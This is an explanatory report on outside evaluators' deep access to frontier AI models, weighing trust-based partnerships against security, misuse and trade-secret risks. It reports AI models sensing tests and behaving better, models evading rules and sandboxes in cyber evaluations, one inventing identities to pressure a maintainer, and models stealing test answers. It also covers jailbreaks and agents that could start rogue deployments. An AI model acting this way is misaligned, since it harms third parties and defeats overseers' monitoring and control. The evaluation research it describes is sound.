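# Trusted Partnerships and Deep Access to AI Models: Is Trust the Only Route?

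## Deep model access and the claim that it requires trust

Most people who use an AI model type in a request and read the answer. Deep access is everything beyond that: the model's internal numbers, its unedited reasoning, versions that the company has not released or has stripped of safeguards, and the company's own records of how it built and tested the model. A developer's staff routinely have much of this access. Outsiders who want to check whether a model is dangerous, or whether the company's account of it is true, mostly do not, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how they could get it. One position is that only outsiders whom the developer trusts can have deep access, and that everyone else should hold AI companies to account by other means. The kinds of deep access differ greatly in what they reveal and what could go wrong, so they are best considered separately.

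### What an evaluator can have access to

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its **weights** are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the developer sets by training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters or logs, and can retrain it. Outside evaluators seldom need a copy, because they can run agreed operations through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This arrangement is called structured access. "Access to the weights" may therefore mean having a copy or only using the weights through an interface, and the two carry very different risks.

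As a model processes text, it computes layers of intermediate numbers called **activations**. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to detect a concept in them, for instance to tell whether the model thinks it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites Anthropic's in-house analysis of its Mythos Preview model. The model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, while its activations pointed to unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Researchers who can also alter activations, a technique known as steering, can suppress that awareness and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic tried this in-house on two models and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

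**Gradients** measure how much an output would change if a weight, an activation or an input changed slightly. An evaluator with gradients can calculate how to change them to break a safeguard, instead of relying on trial and error.

The model's last step is to score every possible next word or word fragment. These scores, the logits, convert into probabilities, which interfaces usually report as **log-probabilities**. Suppose a model gives one particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who draws a thousand samples will see nothing about nine times in ten, whereas one who can read the log-probabilities can compute the chance of that exact answer directly. (This works less neatly for behaviour that can take many forms, which still needs sampling.)

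**Fine-tuning** means training the model further on data the evaluator chooses. Safety training may hide an ability without removing it, and fine-tuning can bring it back, which helps the evaluator estimate the most the model could do if misused. A **helpful-only version** also helps with this, because it answers requests the ordinary model would refuse. When the ordinary model refuses to explain a dangerous procedure, the evaluator can't tell whether it is able to. Helpful-only versions are sensitive because they could give attackers the same answers. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons.

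The **chain of thought** is the text a model writes for itself before answering. Companies often show users only a summary. An evaluator who reads the raw text can sometimes see that a model failed a task on purpose or suspected it was being tested. Evaluators who can edit the text can also test how it affects the model's behaviour. Apollo Research describes a joint project with OpenAI in which researchers removed passages where the company's o3 model reasoned about being evaluated, and the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

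**Checkpoints** are versions of a model saved during or after training. Early checkpoints let outsiders test the model while the company can still make changes. **Internal documents** include summaries of training data, the company's own test results, incident records, and even board minutes. Evaluators need them to find out, for example, whether a reassuring published score came from the model with its safeguards on.

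### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts external access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time, and includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | White-box: adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves |
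| Information | System prompt, topics in and out of the training data, assertions about internal tests, how the safeguards work | Adds tool configurations and a detailed account of internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They would use AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or when the decision to release depends on the result. They also match the levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. They concede that this is their own interpretation and that the Code allows others.

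More access on one dimension does not always make up for less on another. A backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) is very hard to find by querying the model, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset. A large set of documents is also of little use to a team that has only five days.

Papers define the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count the raw chain of thought as black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts chain of thought as grey-box, and puts helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning under "outside-the-box" access, together with source code and documents. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) borrows the AL scale but moves the raw chain of thought up to AL2. If deep access means anything beyond ordinary querying, it begins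 inside AL1. Someone who says that "deep access" requires trust could mean access to a readable chain of thought or to gradients, and the case for caution is much weaker for the chain of thought.

### Who evaluates from outside, and what they get

Few organisations do this work. They include nonprofits such as METR, which measures how long and complex a task AI agents can complete, research groups such as Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and specialist firms such as Irregular (cybersecurity) and Gray Swan (attacks on safeguards). Two government bodies matter most: the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Academics are a much larger and more scattered group, and mostly use models as sold to the public.

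Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, while a select few get earlier or deeper access. The most they knew of was testing through an interface, some non-public documents, chain of thought, helpful-only versions, one staff interview, and private assurances from the company on particular points. Test periods rarely exceeded a few weeks and often lasted only days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas even the lowest of their access levels includes 20 business days. Evaluators also faced very low query limits and models that changed midway through a test. Developers granted access at their own discretion, under confidential contracts negotiated one at a time.

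Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert gathered views from 39 experts through workshops in late 2025 and later consultations. The British defence think tank RUSI ran the project, with support from Google. Their main product is a matrix that rates the security risks of each kind of access, and they too found no common standard for what access evaluators should receive. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, about a May 2026 event, calls current approaches fragmented and largely dependent on private companies.

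In some respects, access has since gone beyond what the January surveys described. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which four companies gave METR their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for which it had the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version (evidently one without the usual guardrails). OpenAI also told METR about incidents that its monitoring had caught inside the company. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

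The partnerships of 2026 have widened outside evaluators' access to reasoning text, unsafeguarded versions and company information but not, as far as is publicly known, to the model's internals, the kind of access for which people most often call trust indispensable. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which external evaluators had piloted white-box access on a closed model. In May, Apollo Research was still asking for access to activations and steering, and for a rule that outsiders get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers. METR's June list of the access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol includes no access to internals.

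### Cooperative and adversarial scrutiny

Cooperative scrutiny is evaluation done with the developer's help. In spring 2026 the UK institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert effort, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not verify the final configuration.

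Adversarial accountability is scrutiny by people who owe the developer nothing and may publish or act against its interests, though their tone need not be hostile. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is an example from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. It compares Anthropic's published report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic reports and with others from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent and checkable the documents are, without testing the models. The centre did not need Anthropic's agreement, but working independently limited it to what the companies had chosen to publish.

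A single organisation can evaluate models both with and without the developer's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels its past evaluations either "Partnership", as for GPT-4.5, or "No company involvement", as for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

### The claim in three parts

The position under dispute joins three statements:

1. Deep access works only where the developer and the evaluator trust each other.
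2. No other route to deep access exists. Neither a legal order nor a technical safeguard can take the place of trust.
3. Adversarial accountability should therefore run through separate channels, chiefly transparency laws, whistleblowers and public testing.

The record largely supports the claim that deep access has so far depended on good relations. But almost all of that access was voluntary, so the record doesn't show what would happen if a regulator ordered access or if hardware made leaks very difficult. Trust has been the usual route, which is evidence that it works but only weak evidence that nothing else would.

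The recommendation about separate channels also needs its own support, because disclosure and leaks may not tell the public enough, even if hostile or indifferent parties can never see inside a model. Brundage and colleagues value transparency rules and whistleblower protection as complements to auditing, but argue that transparency is not enough on its own, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want auditors to have deep access, with their access and finances secure whatever they find. Much of the disagreement is over whether this combination is possible, which the trust-based position denies.

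### Two meanings of "trusted"

A "trusted evaluator" can mean one that somebody has vetted to confirm that its staff are competent, its computers are secure, and it will not leak or misuse what it sees. It can also mean one that the developer has chosen to give access to. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the same evaluator often fits both.

Trust and deep access do not always go together, as the UK institute's year illustrates. By any ordinary standard, the institute is a vetted evaluator. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that government researchers had earlier received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. The institute had also tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled, when Anthropic otherwise restricted that model to selected US organisations. But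 in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release, as Ruberry (2026) also reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

The institute may have been left out for security reasons. Weeks earlier, it had disclosed that AI agents with internet access took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs in its cyber tests. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic said failures in security controls had contributed, and it paused some external cyber evaluations. But Ticong found no public explanation for the institute's omission, so outsiders cannot tell whether it failed a security test or was simply not picked.

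Later that month, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gave the reason as "because they're American companies". That reason concerns who owns the models rather than whether the institute can keep a secret. By 12 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister said pre-release access would continue.

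The usual arguments for restricting deep access are that weights might leak, that someone might misuse an unsafeguarded model, and that competitors might learn trade secrets. These are all reasons to vet people and keep out anyone careless or malicious, but someone other than the developer could do the vetting. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, which could well accredit an auditor that a given company would rather avoid.

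Even if people with deep access must be vetted, it takes a further premise to conclude that the developer should choose them. One possible premise is that only the developer knows its systems well enough to judge who is safe to admit, but this seems doubtful in general, since banks and drug makers admit inspectors they did not select. A better one is that much of what makes deep access useful is volunteered. METR learned of OpenAI's internal incidents because OpenAI told it about them, and an evaluator cannot easily demand a record that it does not know exists. A reluctant company could also comply with the letter of an order while providing a slow interface, thin documentation and unhelpful staff. If companies would act this way, vetting cannot replace their goodwill. This argument depends on a prediction about how companies behave under compulsion, not on the risk of leaks.

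## Security, misuse and intellectual-property reasons for limiting deep access

Security is the obvious reason to limit deep access to a few partners, and a serious one. Nobody can recall a model's weights once someone has copied them. Versions of a model without safeguards are dangerous if the wrong people can use them, even if the weights are never copied. A company's knowledge of how to build models is worth a lot to its competitors and is hard to protect. Each additional person or firm with access is another way for any of this to leak. A developer should therefore give access to only a few outsiders, check them first and bind them by contract.

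Each additional evaluator also seems to bring less benefit without bringing less risk. A fifth evaluator will probably find less that is new than the first did, but a leak from the fifth does just as much damage, much of it to people who had no say in the decision.

### Copied weights

If an evaluator misuses an account on the developer's servers, the developer can close the account and read the logs. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can pass it on, and the developer can't revoke access to it or patch flaws discovered later. People already retrain downloadable models for criminal use. According to Hurel and colleagues, the maker of WormGPT, a 2023 chatbot for criminals, claimed to have retrained an open model on malware data.

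In a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of that study, there are 38 distinct ways of attacking them. The study sets out five levels of security and covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to outside researchers it had approved, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors as well as inadequate protection. The case shows that outsiders can lose control of a model, and that the developer's approval of them was evidently not enough to prevent it.

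The Meta case is also old, and Meta had handed out copies of the weights. Evaluators can work with activations, gradients and fine-tuning through a controlled interface without ever holding a file they could post. Interfaces do leak a little information. Hurel and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who used a commercial language model's ordinary programming interface to recover part of the model, including details of its architecture, though far less than a working copy. The argument that copies can't be recalled is therefore close to decisive against handing out weights, but much weaker against letting people use them on the developer's machines.

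### Versions without safeguards

A helpful-only model on the developer's servers is a smaller risk than a stolen copy because the developer can cut off access, although harm may occur before it does. An attacker who steals an evaluator's password gets a model that will answer requests the public version refuses, and nobody can take the answers back. Criminals already benefit considerably from commercially available models. Hurel and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that criminal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, may have affected at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services.

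A second danger is that AI agents running for hours with their filters off can do damage while pursuing a task set by a well-meaning evaluator. Hurel and colleagues, writing in May 2026, concentrated on harm from human attackers and human error. They mostly set aside harm that starts with the model's own behaviour, but outside testers had several examples of it within three months.

### Process knowledge and distillation

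A competitor who learns how a company trained its model may not need the weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND counts 44 ways of getting at such secrets, which are the techniques, methods and design know-how that make a system better. A company can encrypt and guard weights because they are files, but know-how is spread across source code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads. Someone can pass on a valuable piece of it in a brief conversation, or pick it up from a screen.

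Trust seems hardest to replace when access consists of knowledge, such as internal reports, details of training data and interviews with staff, because no interface can make evaluators forget what they have learned. The same few firms also test models for rival companies, so one person may know secrets from several of them. A developer can demand confidentiality terms, as OpenAI did with METR, and Hurel and colleagues suggest clauses that prohibit competing use and require the destruction of data. But a small nonprofit could never pay for the loss of a major trade secret, so these contracts probably work mostly because evaluators want to be invited back.

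Employees can also take the same knowledge out of the company. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The indictment is evidence that the knowledge is worth stealing, but it doesn't show that outsiders are a greater risk than staff.

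A company can also exploit the same investment without inside knowledge through distillation, which means training its own model on another company's outputs. In September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and puts the amount of distillation at billions of tokens (words or word fragments) since 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. MeriTalk reports that the agencies believe the companies spread their activity over many model providers and cloud platforms to make it harder to detect. Anthropic had earlier alleged that three of the six had more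 than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Fox News reported.

These campaigns give developers some reason to control who gets raw reasoning text or log-probabilities, and in what volume. Both make richer training material than ordinary answers, so rivals that go to such trouble for ordinary answers would presumably go to more for them. But the alleged extraction used ordinary access, at a scale no evaluator needs. Turning away every outside evaluator would not deal with the 24,000 accounts, and a known partner running an agreed set of tests would be much easier to monitor than those accounts.

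### Which kinds of access carry which risks

The matrix by Hurel and colleagues matches risks like these to particular kinds of access. The experts they consulted included staff of frontier AI companies, and Google, which has an interest in how much outsiders get to see, supported the project. Even so, the conclusions are not especially restrictive.

They use seven categories of risk. Model theft means getting a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training process to build something similar, and model manipulation means altering the model to change its behaviour. The other four are getting round the safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and "access persistence", where access stays open after the agreed period. Weaponisation, or using the model to do real harm, has its own column in the matrix,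 but they treat it as a possible outcome of the seven risks.

A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, which would be much harder to carry out without it. Medium means that the access meaningfully helps, and low that its contribution is indirect or limited. The summary speaks of six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows:

| Type of access | Risks that Hurel and colleagues rate high |
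|---|---|
| Querying the model and reading its outputs | Getting round safeguards |
| Reading internals (activations, weights, architecture) | Model theft; accidental exposure |
| Changing internals (fine-tuning, altering activations or safety controls) | Manipulation; getting round safeguards; weaponisation; access persistence |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction; accidental exposure |
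| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connections to other systems | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access persistence |

Write access, the ability to change a model's internals, is the riskiest kind of access. Someone who has it can remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Unlike a jailbreak, which ends with the session, these changes affect everyone who uses the model afterwards. The risk is inconvenient for evaluators, because fine-tuning, one of the better ways to find out the most a model can do, is a form of write access.

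The rating seems to be based on the assumption that the altered model will be deployed. If an evaluator fine-tunes an isolated copy on the developer's servers and the developer then deletes it, ordinary users never use it. The remaining risk is roughly that of a helpful-only model, since the evaluator, or someone with the evaluator's password, has a model without safeguards for a few weeks. That risk is real but much smaller than the risk from a backdoor in a product with a billion users.

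Reading internals has only two high ratings, but one is for theft, which nobody can undo. The row also groups activations with weights. A researcher who wants activations to train a probe doesn't need to be able to download the model, and would reasonably want the two rated separately.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and open to revision. They say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Most of their examples also come from settings other than evaluation. Of the cases illustrating their categories, only LLaMA involved a developer that had given outsiders access to study a model. The rest include an indicted employee, a chatbot supplier's stolen credentials, and a contractor that left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to anyone. This may be because evaluators rarely leak or because the public rarely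 hears about it when they do.

Every type of access carries some risk, including plain querying, but the study rejects a "blanket restriction" in favour of controls that fit the particular risk. These include screening people, logging, isolated environments, passwords that expire automatically, and a security assessment of the evaluator before access begins. The study excludes government regulators and law enforcement, so the matrix doesn't show whether a regulator could hold the same access safely.

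### How the risk grows with the number of partners

The claim that each added party is another way in is partly arithmetic. The figures below are illustrative, since the real rates are unknown (Hurel and colleagues want people to start collecting such data). Suppose that each partner has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year and that the partners' leaks are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of *n* partners leaks is then

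1 − (1 − 0.01)^*n*

which comes to 4.9% for five partners and 39.5% for fifty. On these numbers, a developer that moved from five partners to fifty would go from a leak every twenty years or so to an even chance of one within about a year and a half.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as a few variations show:

| Illustrative assumption | Yearly chance of at least one leak, 5 partners | 50 partners |
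|---|---|---|
| 1% each, independent | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| Vetting cuts each partner's chance to 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| As above, but vetting misses one partner with a 10% chance | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| 0.1% each, plus a 2% chance that a tool they all use fails | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| 1% each, but all through one common weakness | 1% | 1% |

Fifty partners that each have a 0.1% chance of leaking or misusing a model pose about the same total risk as five that each have a 1% chance. The number of partners a developer can safely have therefore depends on how well it vets them, and with poor vetting even a few are risky. One careless partner among five good ones can account for nearly all the risk, so the quality of the worst partner matters more than the number of partners.

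Partners may also share weaknesses. If five well-vetted partners all depend on the same tool, about four fifths of the risk comes from that tool, so dropping a partner or two hardly helps. In the last row, all fifty partners leak at once or not at all, which makes a leak in any given year less likely but leaves the expected number of leaks per year the same as in the first row. Leaking all at once may not matter much for stolen weights, since one copy is enough to do the damage, but it matters a great deal where each failure has its own victims.

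The risk of a leak grows with the length of access as well as the number of partners. Five partners who each have a 1% chance of a leak per year have a 22% chance of at least one leak over five years, so ending access promptly reduces the risk about as much as choosing fewer partners. All of these figures exclude the developer's own chance of a leak. If that were 10% a year, adding the five partners from the first row would raise the total to 14.4%. Decisions about partners should be based on this increase, which is smaller when the developer's own risk is higher.

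### The Mythos Preview breach

Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general sale because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations, for defensive work. On 7 April 2026, the day of the announcement, a small group on the chat platform Discord also gained access, without authorisation. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says they got in through the environment of one of Anthropic's outside vendors, apparently with some help from someone who worked for a contractor.

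The group could use the model, but no public report says that it got the weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access reached its core systems or went beyond the vendor's environment, though Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says other proprietary Anthropic models may also have been exposed. The members reportedly described themselves as curious and, luckily, did not use the model for cyberattacks. They were still using it when Bloomberg reported the breach two weeks later. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), says that there were three intruders and that Anthropic had revoked their access by 28 April.

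Both trust and design failed here. A contractor's worker, whom Anthropic had trusted only through the contractor, seems to have abused a position of trust. The vendor's environment also let in people who had no account of their own and who knew a few things about how Anthropic arranges its systems. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), some of that knowledge came from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. Vetting the launch partners more carefully would not have addressed the problems at either the vendor or Mercor.

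David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access and each additional person made a leak more likely. The incident is the best real-world support for limiting how many people have access. It also suggests that the number of people matters more than the number of organisations. A bank or cloud provider with hundreds of users is a much bigger risk than an evaluation team of ten, and the Glasswing partners had the model for their own security work rather than to evaluate it. Anthropic could also end the leak by switching off access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

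### Test boundaries that failed in July 2026

The incidents of the following summer did involve evaluators, including two of the most experienced. In each incident, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity exercise acted against real systems or people outside the test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately turned on internet access, so that agents could download tools and work as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most serious of the 19 unauthorised actions, the attempt to plant malicious code, in which the agent invented several identities to pressure a real maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on alert humans.

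Nobody at AISI leaked anything or abused their access. OpenAI (2026) notes that the agents had instructions about which simulated networks they could attack, but none about how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and AISI then stopped everything within about an hour.

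Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with the cybersecurity firm Irregular left Anthropic's models with internet access during tests there, although their prompts said they had none. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems, belonging to three organisations. In the worst case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The models had their safety training, unlike helpful-only versions, but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts on its public models.

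Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of names to "human oversight" and says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. It also says that such evaluations usually have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, which can't leave much time to check the set-up. The firm found no evidence that its customers' systems were breached or their data leaked. This is relevant to the case for trust, because the AI companies' secrets apparently stayed safe. But as Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, the assurance covers only the AI companies and could mislead readers about the third parties whose systems the models broke into.

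Few partners could have better credentials on paper than Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study on protecting weights. Any sensible vetting would have passed the firm, but it would not have revealed an open network connection in one test environment. The Record reports that the same environment also caused incidents with models from OpenAI and Meta, so one weakness at a trusted supplier affected three competing developers.

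OpenAI's other incident that month is a useful comparison because it involved no outside partner. The company's own staff were testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with reduced refusals, on the company's own machines in an environment isolated from the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw, got out of the environment, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. The breach was arguably more severe than either of the other two.

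The cause, then, was mostly environment design, along with models that continued when they should have stopped. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) put more blame on the models, which had been willing to take harmful actions for a narrow goal and may have explained away signs that their targets were real. Distrust of the evaluators hardly features in either account. Still, the incidents support the claim that models without safeguards are dangerous in themselves, more so than most people would have said in the spring. Even a well-meaning evaluator who keeps every secret can cause a break-in at a company unaware of the test.

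### Whether wider access would have gone worse

Someone who favours a small circle can answer that these failures happened to some of the world's best-equipped testers, and that a wider group would have done worse. AISI had a security team that noticed strange traffic and shut the tests down within the hour. A university group with the same model and no such team might not have known about the problem until the victims reported it. A small circle is also easier to direct. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Within about five weeks, it had asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a common set of practices. Coordinating such a response across several hundred groups would be slow at best.

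The security argument for limiting access seems right for agents without filters, because few organisations can contain one and a failure would harm third parties. It is much less persuasive for access to a model's raw reasoning or log-probabilities, since neither the Mythos breach nor the July incidents involved that kind of access.

The small circle was also not especially good at noticing problems. The earliest of the Irregular incidents dates from April, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about any of them until late July. Anthropic started looking for such incidents because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach. One faulty environment affected three developers at once because there were few suppliers. If more evaluators had built their own environments, there might well have been more failures in total, but each would probably have affected fewer developers.

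Anthropic has since resumed outside cyber evaluations under new practices. Testers must keep the internet off by default and verify this before every evaluation, check that the task is solvable, tell the model plainly what is out of bounds, and monitor runs as they happen. Any competent organisation could meet these conditions, whether or not it was on good terms with Anthropic. Somebody would have to inspect the environments, which limits the number of testers, but that limit depends on how many inspectors there are, not on whom the developer trusts.

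## What trusted partnerships have delivered so far

The risk of leaks gives a developer a reason to admit few outsiders, but it doesn't show that admitting them does any good. Defenders of trusted access therefore also argue that a company acting out of goodwill volunteers things that would be hard to obtain by order, such as candid explanations from staff, reports of internal incidents and early versions of a model.

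Partnerships have produced all of these. Most of the well-documented cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and the public accounts come largely from the companies and their partners.

### Finding and fixing flaws with government testers

OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a project with each.

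CAISI staff had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. This helped them learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws, which at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and pose as the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

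The British project was closer and longer. From May 2025, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to cause biological harm. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards, helpful-only models, the internal policy on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so the testers could attack others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met roughly weekly until GPT-5 came out in August. Each time AISI got past the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and AISI tried again, sometimes on a configuration built for the purpose.

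AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining the classifiers that detect misuse. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to develop an attack that beat the whole system, and developing it set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

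This is OpenAI's own account, and a company is likely to write up the collaborations that went well. But the British project involved work that would be hard for a regulator to require. A regulator could make a company hand over a helpful-only model, but much of the value here came from three months of attack and repair, during which OpenAI's engineers adapted the tests. The American project is weaker evidence that trust is needed. CAISI attacked a product that was already on sale, so an independent security researcher might have found the same flaws, though they would have started with less knowledge of how the system worked.

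In both projects, the company and the testers also both wanted a product that is harder to attack. Companies have little reason to resist that kind of scrutiny (though governments can still interfere, as the White House briefly did in September 2026 when it asked for American reviews to come before British ones). Companies might be less forthcoming with evidence that their own safety claims are weak, and METR's work is a better test of whether they share it.

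### METR's pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR's Frontier Risk Report assessed whether the AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Earlier evaluations had mostly looked at one model shortly before its release. METR instead assessed each company as a whole because it believed the risk from internal use doesn't depend on when models are publicly released. It designed the exercise so that it could be repeated periodically.

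Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

METR sorted the evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises what it found under each:

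- **Means.** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, along with what the companies said about their own use of agents. Where progress was cheap to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.
- **Motive.** Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.
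- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it could fail.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments at the time, but not highly robust ones. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

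Some of the evidence would have been very hard to get without the companies. Monitoring that reads a model's reasoning text is useful only if the model has to write its reasoning down. METR could partly test this from outside by measuring how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning. But it also learned, from information the companies shared about how their models are built, that each company's best model could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without a chain of thought. That is much firmer evidence than a benchmark score. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning text to look legible.

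The report also drew on the work of a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents and found several new weaknesses. METR says an Anthropic employee started this collaboration, separately from the pilot. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, later spent three weeks on similar tests at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities.

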